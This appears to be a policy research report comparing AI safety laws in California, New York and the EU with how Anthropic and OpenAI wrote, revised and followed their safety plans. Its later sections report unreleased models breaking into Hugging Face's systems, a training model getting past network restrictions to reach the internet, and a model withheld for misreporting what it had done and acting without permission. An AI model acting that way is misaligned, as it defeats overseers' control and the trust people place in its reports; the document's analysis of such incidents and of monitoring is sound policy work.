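In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills about who might carry out such checks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors, which the law calls "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A designated auditor may charge the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

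SB 813 makes it easier for developers to buy verification from these auditors but does not require them to. It sets no substantive standard, and the agency writes criteria for auditors, not models. The law also states that failing to meet a standard under it does not by itself make anyone liable.

However, if someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, the developer's having had an audit is relevant to the case but does not settle it. Krawiec found that many courts treated the existence of a harassment policy as proof of care. Under California's wording, judges should not go that far, but a developer can still show a favourable audit to a jury.

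The July 2026 version of SB 813 was much more ambitious than the final law. It would have created a seven-member commission, including the attorney general and representatives of business, workers and academia. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have published minimum and advanced safety standards. Under the advanced standard, an auditor would have assessed whether a system had reached an "appropriate" level of risk. Failing that standard would not by itself have made a developer liable, so the standard would have been a benchmark rather than a binding limit. Still, California officials would have had to practise deciding how safe a model should be. The final law contains neither the commission nor its standards.

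### The duties that dropped out

SB 813 was the latest of several bills to lose its stricter parts.

| Bill | What dropped out | What became law instead |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, outside audits, a state board | SB 53's duty to write and follow a plan |
| SB 53, narrowed by September 2025 | Audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million, the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered | No audits, fines of up to $1 million, yearly advice on definitions |
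| RAISE Act, replaced in March 2026 | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | A duty to write and follow a plan |
| SB 813, narrowed in summer 2026 | A commission to publish safety standards | Criteria for choosing auditors |

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, which is in effect a duty of reasonable care. It also contained a prescriptive rule that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order as well as a penalty. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat, the penalty could have been up to 10% of the computing cost of training it for a first offence and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

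Under SB 1047, the developer whose plan allowed 100 dangerous answers could not have defended itself just by pointing to that plan. The attorney general could have argued that other developers allowed only 10, and that a model that gave 90 posed an unreasonable risk. The developer could have replied that its questions were easier, or that correct answers do not mean a novice could build a weapon. A judge, rather than the company, would then have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, with little science to rely on.

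The first version of the RAISE Act contained a similar duty. According to ARI, it required reasonable safety protocols and safeguards and banned the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The act passed with bipartisan support and became law in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to amend it. One of her objections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, was that it dealt with large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments repealed the whole article and brought the act into line with California's law.

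Her objection had some merit. The court that threw out the FTC's order against LabMD criticised the word "reasonable" on similar grounds. But a legislature can fix vagueness by writing a specific limit or authorising an agency to write one. New York instead removed the duty and gave its agency power over the planning requirements that replaced it.

### Whether stricter limits were within reach

On one reading, these planning laws displaced limits that legislators could have had. The legislatures of California and New York, two large states, passed bans on releasing unreasonably risky models within about a year of each other. California's ban lacked only the governor's signature, and New York's had become law.

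On the other reading, plans were all that could pass. Newsom rejected the stricter bill, and Hochul accepted New York's only on condition that legislators rewrite it. Legislators weakened even SB 53, removing its audits to satisfy opponents and cutting its maximum fine by nine-tenths. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If industry groups could defeat an audit more than four years away, an enforceable limit on releases probably could not have passed that year.

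In California, the order of events supports this second reading. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before SB 53 existed, so no planning law can have made the limit seem unnecessary. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whatever their use, and that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that bad actors should face "severe consequences", a phrase that is hard to apply to SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

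New York better fits the view that safety plans take the place of binding standards. When legislators rewrote the RAISE Act, they could draw on SB 53, which the industry already had to follow in California. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Hochul could therefore drop the RAISE Act's ban and still sign a law on AI safety. In Massachusetts in 1989, a duty to plan similarly replaced a proposed power to ban chemicals, but New York's ban had already been enacted. Hochul might have insisted on removing the ban even without California's example, so SB 53 may have influenced what replaced the ban more than the decision to replace it.

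Some people think plans were also the better policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing a maximum test score into a statute, but a weaker one against the bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, because courts can apply a word such as "unreasonable" to new models without an amendment to the law.

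ARI accepts that SB 53 is a good first step towards transparency but disagrees about the powers a federal version should include. It wants agencies to be able to turn the best practices in companies' plans into minimum safety measures, and to act quickly if they discover an imminent danger. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues proposed, and it would give officials a way to use what they learn from the plans.

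The later laws go somewhat further than California's. Illinois adopted audits less than a year after California dropped them, and set a start date two years earlier than the one California had considered. New York gave an agency more power than California did. State legislatures can evidently build on one another's planning laws, but so far they have added verification and reporting without setting limits.

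Support for binding limits has also grown among developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency" and that government should block the release of frontier models that do not meet high safety standards. On the learning view, some companies required to write safety plans will come to support stricter rules. But the reason Amodei gave, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes him, was that the risks were now "clearly here", and he did not credit the plans. Within three months of his essay, California's legislators had removed even the non-binding safety standards from SB 813.

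## How AI developers have written, changed and followed their plans

Anthropic published the first safety plan for frontier AI in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar plans by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Developers now describe some dangerous abilities in almost the same terms, and a regulator could borrow those descriptions. But Anthropic and OpenAI still decide for themselves how much risk to accept. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The same year, OpenAI twice halted training and held back a new model, partly for reasons its published plans did not cover.

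### One plan for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep their own safety policy separate from the document they wrote for regulators. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company addresses SB 53 in its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official plan under SB 53. Its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026), and includes practices that go beyond the law.

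Anthropic and OpenAI have ordinary reasons for keeping their own safety plans separate from the ones they publish under SB 53. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean things like threats to human existence, a much higher bar than SB 53's 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI wants its own framework to change as the science does. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow the plan it publishes under the law, so California may be unable to enforce a stricter promise that appears only in the other plan. The attorney general would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements. Keeping two plans therefore makes it easier for a company to promise less in the one it is legally required to follow.

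### Where the plans agree

OpenAI and Anthropic would both treat a new model as dangerous if it could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. OpenAI's second tier for biological weapons covers models that give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background. Anthropic uses nearly the same threshold and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. Each company also has a higher threshold for models that could help skilled people create new weapons.

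| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI's plan for SB 53, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk thresholds** | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; manipulation still "exploratory" |
| **Safeguards** | For weapons, filters at least as robust as its earlier ones, plus access controls and security measures | Whatever brings the risk to an acceptable level |
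| **Internal use** | Regular reports cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they evade oversight |
| **Outside review** | Required if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important evidence, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it | Optional |

An official could turn the two weapons thresholds into a legal definition without much trouble, but would still have to settle some details. For instance, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while the baseline for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the best AI models of 2023. A bigger gap is that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company did not explain the omission, but Williams and Freund suggest it may consider cyberattacks unlikely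 to cause a catastrophe.

The plans are much less useful for deciding what a developer must achieve. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but does not define "acceptable". Anthropic says it expects to be able to make a strong argument that its models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known weapons, but it does not guarantee this. Neither plan sets a limit on how many of the biology graduate's questions a filter may let through, and xAI's plan no longer does.

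Company staff also make most of the judgments. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were to approve the response to a dangerous model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company also hires an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe enough.

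Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Britain's offshore regulator does roughly this when it accepts or questions a safety case.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

METR, a research group that tests AI models, published an early comparison of three developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment. This commitment to halt, which might have given a regulator a ready-made rule, turned out to be one of the least stable parts of the plans.

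Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The current version commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must at least match them. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

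Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by the weakness of its tests. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

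Anthropic's experience is a problem for the learning view. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments to act, but it could not tell whether some models had crossed its thresholds. A regulator reading the same results would have the same difficulty, and would probably know less about the model.

Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the highest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". It feared that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

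This last argument depends on how much more dangerous a rival would become if Anthropic paused. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anthropic's models create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless rival's create a 3% chance. If Anthropic pauses, it removes its own 1%, but the rival may gain customers and staff and move faster. Pausing still lowers the total risk if the rival's risk rises to 3.5%, but not if it rises to 5%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

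Williams and Freund's first reaction to the change was negative. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own plans. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. I think that is their best criticism, because a standard that bound every developer would remove most of the disadvantage of stopping.

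Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. The old pledge had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public risk reports every three to six months.

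The escape clause makes the change smaller than it looks, but the clause had broadened over time. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and by 2026 the exception had in effect become the general rule.

### How smaller promises changed

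Anthropic's earlier revisions followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In 2024 the company reviewed its own compliance and reported several shortfalls, including finishing one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, according to Anthropic (2026). Some tests had also not been designed to establish the fixed safety margin the policy called for, and the new policy replaced it with a more general requirement.

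When Anthropic's practice fell short of its plan, the company closed part of the gap by changing the plan. Its reasons were sensible, since rushed tests can miss things and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. The shortfalls were minor, and the public knows about them because Anthropic disclosed them.

The best evidence that a plan can constrain the developer that wrote it also comes from Anthropic. The company says it developed better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet its own requirements, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Some other developers have since adopted similar filters. In May 2025, however, Anthropic also narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that, for these weapons, outsiders who bypassed the filters were a more likely danger than employees who stole the model.

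### Did all three leading developers retreat?

In August 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claimed that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments over the previous two years. The article lists no incidents. ARI evidently meant Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which it names as leading developers in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

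The claim is right about Anthropic, as the change between its two texts shows. It is at least partly right about OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder. Its plan, like Anthropic's, therefore came to include an exception for competition. ARI's article gives no evidence about Google, so that part of the claim remains unproven.

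OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's main framework. A year later, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, probably because that document also has to satisfy a European code of practice. Legal duties may therefore have led OpenAI to restore a topic it had dropped, though it has not yet set thresholds for it.

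### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The most specific allegation of a breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classed as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released it without them. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect.

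OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune (2026), it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. That description fits the Midas Project's reading but does not settle whether the framework also had a second condition. As of December 2026, California's attorney general had apparently announced no action over the allegation.

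It is troubling that OpenAI explained what its rule meant in the same report where it applied the rule to a new product. A regulator that had written the requirement could have interpreted it beforehand. Instead, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that a company's own ambiguous sentence meant something the company denies. The FTC would recognise this difficulty from LabMD.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commitments seem to give way whenever they conflict with releasing a model. OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 shows that this claim is too broad.

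### Pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

During a test in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that one of the models appeared to have met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and the head of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level before development can continue.

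In its next announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

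The plan seems to have affected what OpenAI did in this case. The company had not established that Astra was at the Critical level, but it treated its uncertainty as sufficient reason to act. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes the same practice.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans were least specific about the models that worried the companies most. The 2025 critique noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, with a possibly Critical model already in development, the company was still designing safeguards and, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, rewriting the framework. Anthropic had likewise left its higher safety levels largely undefined and rewrote its policy before reaching them. This vagueness is understandable, but it gave outsiders little to hold the companies to when those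 models arrived.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader slowdown. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It began monitoring more of its models' activity, and estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity itself.

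On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account.

OpenAI then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) reports the interview, and also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users.

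It isn't clear that either of OpenAI's plans required this. The loss-of-control tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework mainly concern what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in what it tended to do. OpenAI also calls most of those tiers exploratory. The company seems to have been stricter than its published thresholds, and it also had a commercial reason, since customers don't want software that misreports its own work. If it had released the model and explained why the risk was acceptable, California would probably have had no case under SB 53.

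Anthropic dropped its pledge using the same discretion that OpenAI used to hold back a model its rules may not have covered. Officials cannot infer from either decision what the next company will do under more financial pressure.

### Measures a regulator could copy

OpenAI's response to the incidents produced more usable rules than its frameworks had. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI now monitors all internal models that use tools. It has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to IT之家.

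An inspector could check each of these fairly easily, much as a data security inspector can check for encryption. They would make good prescriptive rules if other developers can adopt them at a reasonable cost. But as at Lac-Mégantic, their content came more from accidents and near misses than from the plans written beforehand.

OpenAI also went further than such measures in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally as a safety case. The company called such cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

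By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's safety cases do not need outside approval, which gives offshore safety cases most of their force.

OpenAI, like Anthropic's chief executive, now wants stricter laws. In August it argued that California's law should go further, though it had lobbied against that law the year before. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thinks stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Stricter rules could still be good if OpenAI has that motive, but the motive would be a reason for someone else to write them.

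Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common standards would make companies' test results easier to compare. But if the developers control the body, they will still decide how much risk is acceptable.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises an OpenAI proposal from around the beginning of December. It would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI similarly left open where the limit would be and what a developer would have to show to pass.

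## Risk assessments for online platforms and AI models in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and its AI Act of 2024 requires the same of developers of the most capable AI models. Unlike California's SB 53, both laws let officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, question whether a company has done enough, even if it followed its own plan. By December 2026, the Commission had told TikTok and Meta to change how their apps work, though mostly in preliminary findings. Its only demands of AI developers had been for information.

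### What platforms must do

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess their "systemic risks" every year and before launching a feature that could seriously affect those risks. The risks include illegal content, threats to elections and harm to people's mental health, especially children's. Under Article 35, they must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce these risks. They must also pay an outside auditor to check their compliance every year.

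Suppose a video app finds that its endless feed keeps teenagers awake, and responds with a reminder that they can dismiss with one tap. If the law only made companies follow their plans, the app would comply by showing the reminder, but Article 35 lets the Commission object that the reminder doesn't work. The article resembles Britain's rule that oil companies must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In both cases, legislators set a general standard at the outset, and officials work out what it means for each company.

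### The TikTok Lite case

In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain called TikTok Lite, which gave users points for watching and liking videos. Users could exchange the points for gift vouchers. TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, so the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August, the Commission accepted TikTok's commitment to permanently withdraw the rewards programme from the EU and made that commitment legally binding.

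The case took 105 days and ended in a substantive requirement that binds only TikTok. It was also unusually easy, because the Commission could point to a missing document and did not have to decide how addictive an app may be.

### From guidelines to design changes

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors online. They recommend that platforms make children's accounts private by default and switch off autoplay and push notifications. They also advise platforms to choose videos based more on what children say they want to see and less on what they have watched. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform protects minors well enough.

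In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that infinite scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, according to Eunews (2026).

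A third set of findings, on 6 November, concerned TikTok's "For You" feed, which can show a user who watches videos about sadness or body image more and more of the same. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the findings cover both TikTok's risk assessment and its safeguards. TikTok already recommended more varied videos and offered a "not interested" button. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that the Commission concluded the variety did not significantly reduce how many such videos users saw, and that the button might not change the feed because the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences and stop using viewing time to choose videos.

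If that becomes a final decision, a duty to assess risk will have produced something close to a prescriptive rule. TikTok can first read the Commission's file and reply in writing. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok rejects these findings too and could face a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for $186 billion in revenue in 2025, 6% of which is about $11 billion.

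Final decisions have been more common in cases about transparency, where officials can more easily show that a company failed to publish something.

| Case | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment and safety** | | |
| TikTok Lite, August 2024 | Rewards for watching videos | Final, binding commitments |
| TikTok, February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| TikTok, July 2026 | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
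| Meta, July 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| TikTok, November 2026 | Repeated harmful videos | Preliminary finding |
| **Transparency** | | |
| TikTok, October 2025 | Researchers' access to data | Preliminary finding |
| TikTok, December 2025 | Information about advertisements | Final, binding commitments |
| X, December 2025 | Misleading verification badges, advertisements, researchers' access to data | Final, fine of €120 million |

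These cases are some of the better evidence for the learning view. According to Eunews, the Commission's investigation of Meta drew on the company's risk assessments, internal documents and answers to official questions. Officials therefore used what companies had written to decide what to demand of them. But critics of social media had been proposing limits on autoplay and endless feeds for years, so the ideas did not come from the assessments.

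The process is slow. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach a preliminary finding. In September 2026, 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts had secured protections for children more quickly. A Commission spokesman replied that the American case had taken three years. He added that neither Meta nor TikTok had offered commitments good enough to close the cases, and that the Commission was working on a proposal for a social media ban. If legislators adopt the proposal, a binding rule will have followed several years of enforcing a planning duty.

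### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model falls into this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

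Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission expects developers to address, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

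SB 53 only makes a developer follow its own plan. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to mitigate risks, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak plan may still break the law. However, the article does not say how much risk may remain.

### One risk under the code of practice

A code of practice published in July 2025 specifies many of the steps. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. The European Parliament's research service describes the code as non-binding guidance (EPRS, 2025). Developers can refuse to sign it and show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

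The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer in the earlier example, which has $2 billion in revenue and tests its models on 200 restricted questions about biological weapons, therefore can't leave that danger out of its assessment.

The developer first works out how its model could help someone cause harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be. It then sets its own acceptance criteria. It might decide, as before, that the risk becomes unacceptable once a model answers more than 100 of the questions. But it must justify the figure and include a safety margin, since the test may understate what the model can do. If the developer thinks a skilled user could get 20 more answers out of the model than its testers did, it should treat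 80 as the limit.

Next the developer tests the model, usually with the help of outside evaluators. The code lets the developer test without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. If the model answers 90 questions and the limit is 80, the developer has to add safeguards until the risk meets its criteria, or hold the model back.

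Before releasing a model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report gives the results and the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The AI Office also receives the developer's safety plan. Unlike Britain's offshore regulator, it does not have to approve either document first.

If the developer had kept its limit at 100, California could not have objected to a model that answered 90. But the AI Office could ask why the limit was not 10 and whether the developer had mitigated the risk. The developer would answer that it had followed every step of an official code. The AI Office could reply that the code requires the written justification to be a good one. No court has yet decided which of them would be right.

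The maximum penalty is also much larger than in California. The Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, 3% is $60 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

### Three routes to a binding limit

The first route is a harmonised standard, a technical document that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Such a standard could specify which biology test to use and the highest acceptable score. Developers could still choose another method, but they would have to show that it worked equally well. No harmonised standard for these duties appears to exist yet.

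The second route is a set of common rules written by the Commission itself. The provision reproduced in *Article 56 codes of practice* allows this if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office considers it inadequate. The code was ready three weeks before the deadline, and the Commission judged it adequate. The Commission would have to reverse that judgment to use this power now. A developer might argue that it is too late to do so, because the provision is unclear about whether the 2025 deadline also applies to a finding of inadequacy.

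The Act as adopted in 2024 also let the Commission approve the code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Approval would strengthen the code's status but would not add a limit on risk, because the code lets developers choose their own limits.

The third route is an order to a single company. The 2024 text in the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding, as it did with TikTok Lite.

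An order is probably the quickest way to create a binding requirement, because the Commission needs evidence about only one model. An order requiring one chatbot to refuse certain questions would not bind other developers, though they would learn from it what the Commission considers unacceptable.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Commission can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

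| Date in 2026 | Formal step |
|---|---|
| Late August | Requests for information to leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring |
| Late August | Requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data |
| 6 November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

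*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The warning was not a formal step.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told journalists the Commission could also open investigations. Her remark suggests that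 the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation, although some news outlets had already described the requests as one.

By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine against any AI developer under the Act.

#### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The first dispute may be about whether the Commission can act on these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face, so some lawyers think the Act did not apply to them. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the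 EU market.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand better safeguards for a released chatbot but might have to wait before acting on a more dangerous model that has not been released. California's law is weaker but covers internal use.

### Whether these routes make standards likelier

The AI Act makes it easier for EU regulators than for those in American states to turn what they learn from developers into requirements. If the AI Office learns from several developers' reports that one kind of filter works much better than the others, the Commission has ways to require something similar without a new law, while officials in California and New York would probably need one.

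All three routes depend heavily on the Commission's willingness to act, however, so their chances of success are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 20% chance of producing a limit within five years. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the same political pressure would block all of them, the chance stays close to 20%. The Commission's willingness to act may therefore matter more than the number of powers it has.

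#### Industry influence

Developers know more about their models than the people who write codes and standards, and they can afford to send experts to every meeting. European standards bodies rely heavily on volunteers from industry. Developers might therefore help write a standard that mostly describes what they already do, and then be presumed to comply with the law.

The code shows some of this influence, because it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. But Meta's refusal to sign suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft demanded more than the AI Act did and that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving it unchanged. A developer could use a similar argument against a maximum test score. The Commission would have a better reply than the American meat inspectors had in the Supreme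 Beef case, because Article 55 explicitly requires developers to mitigate risk.

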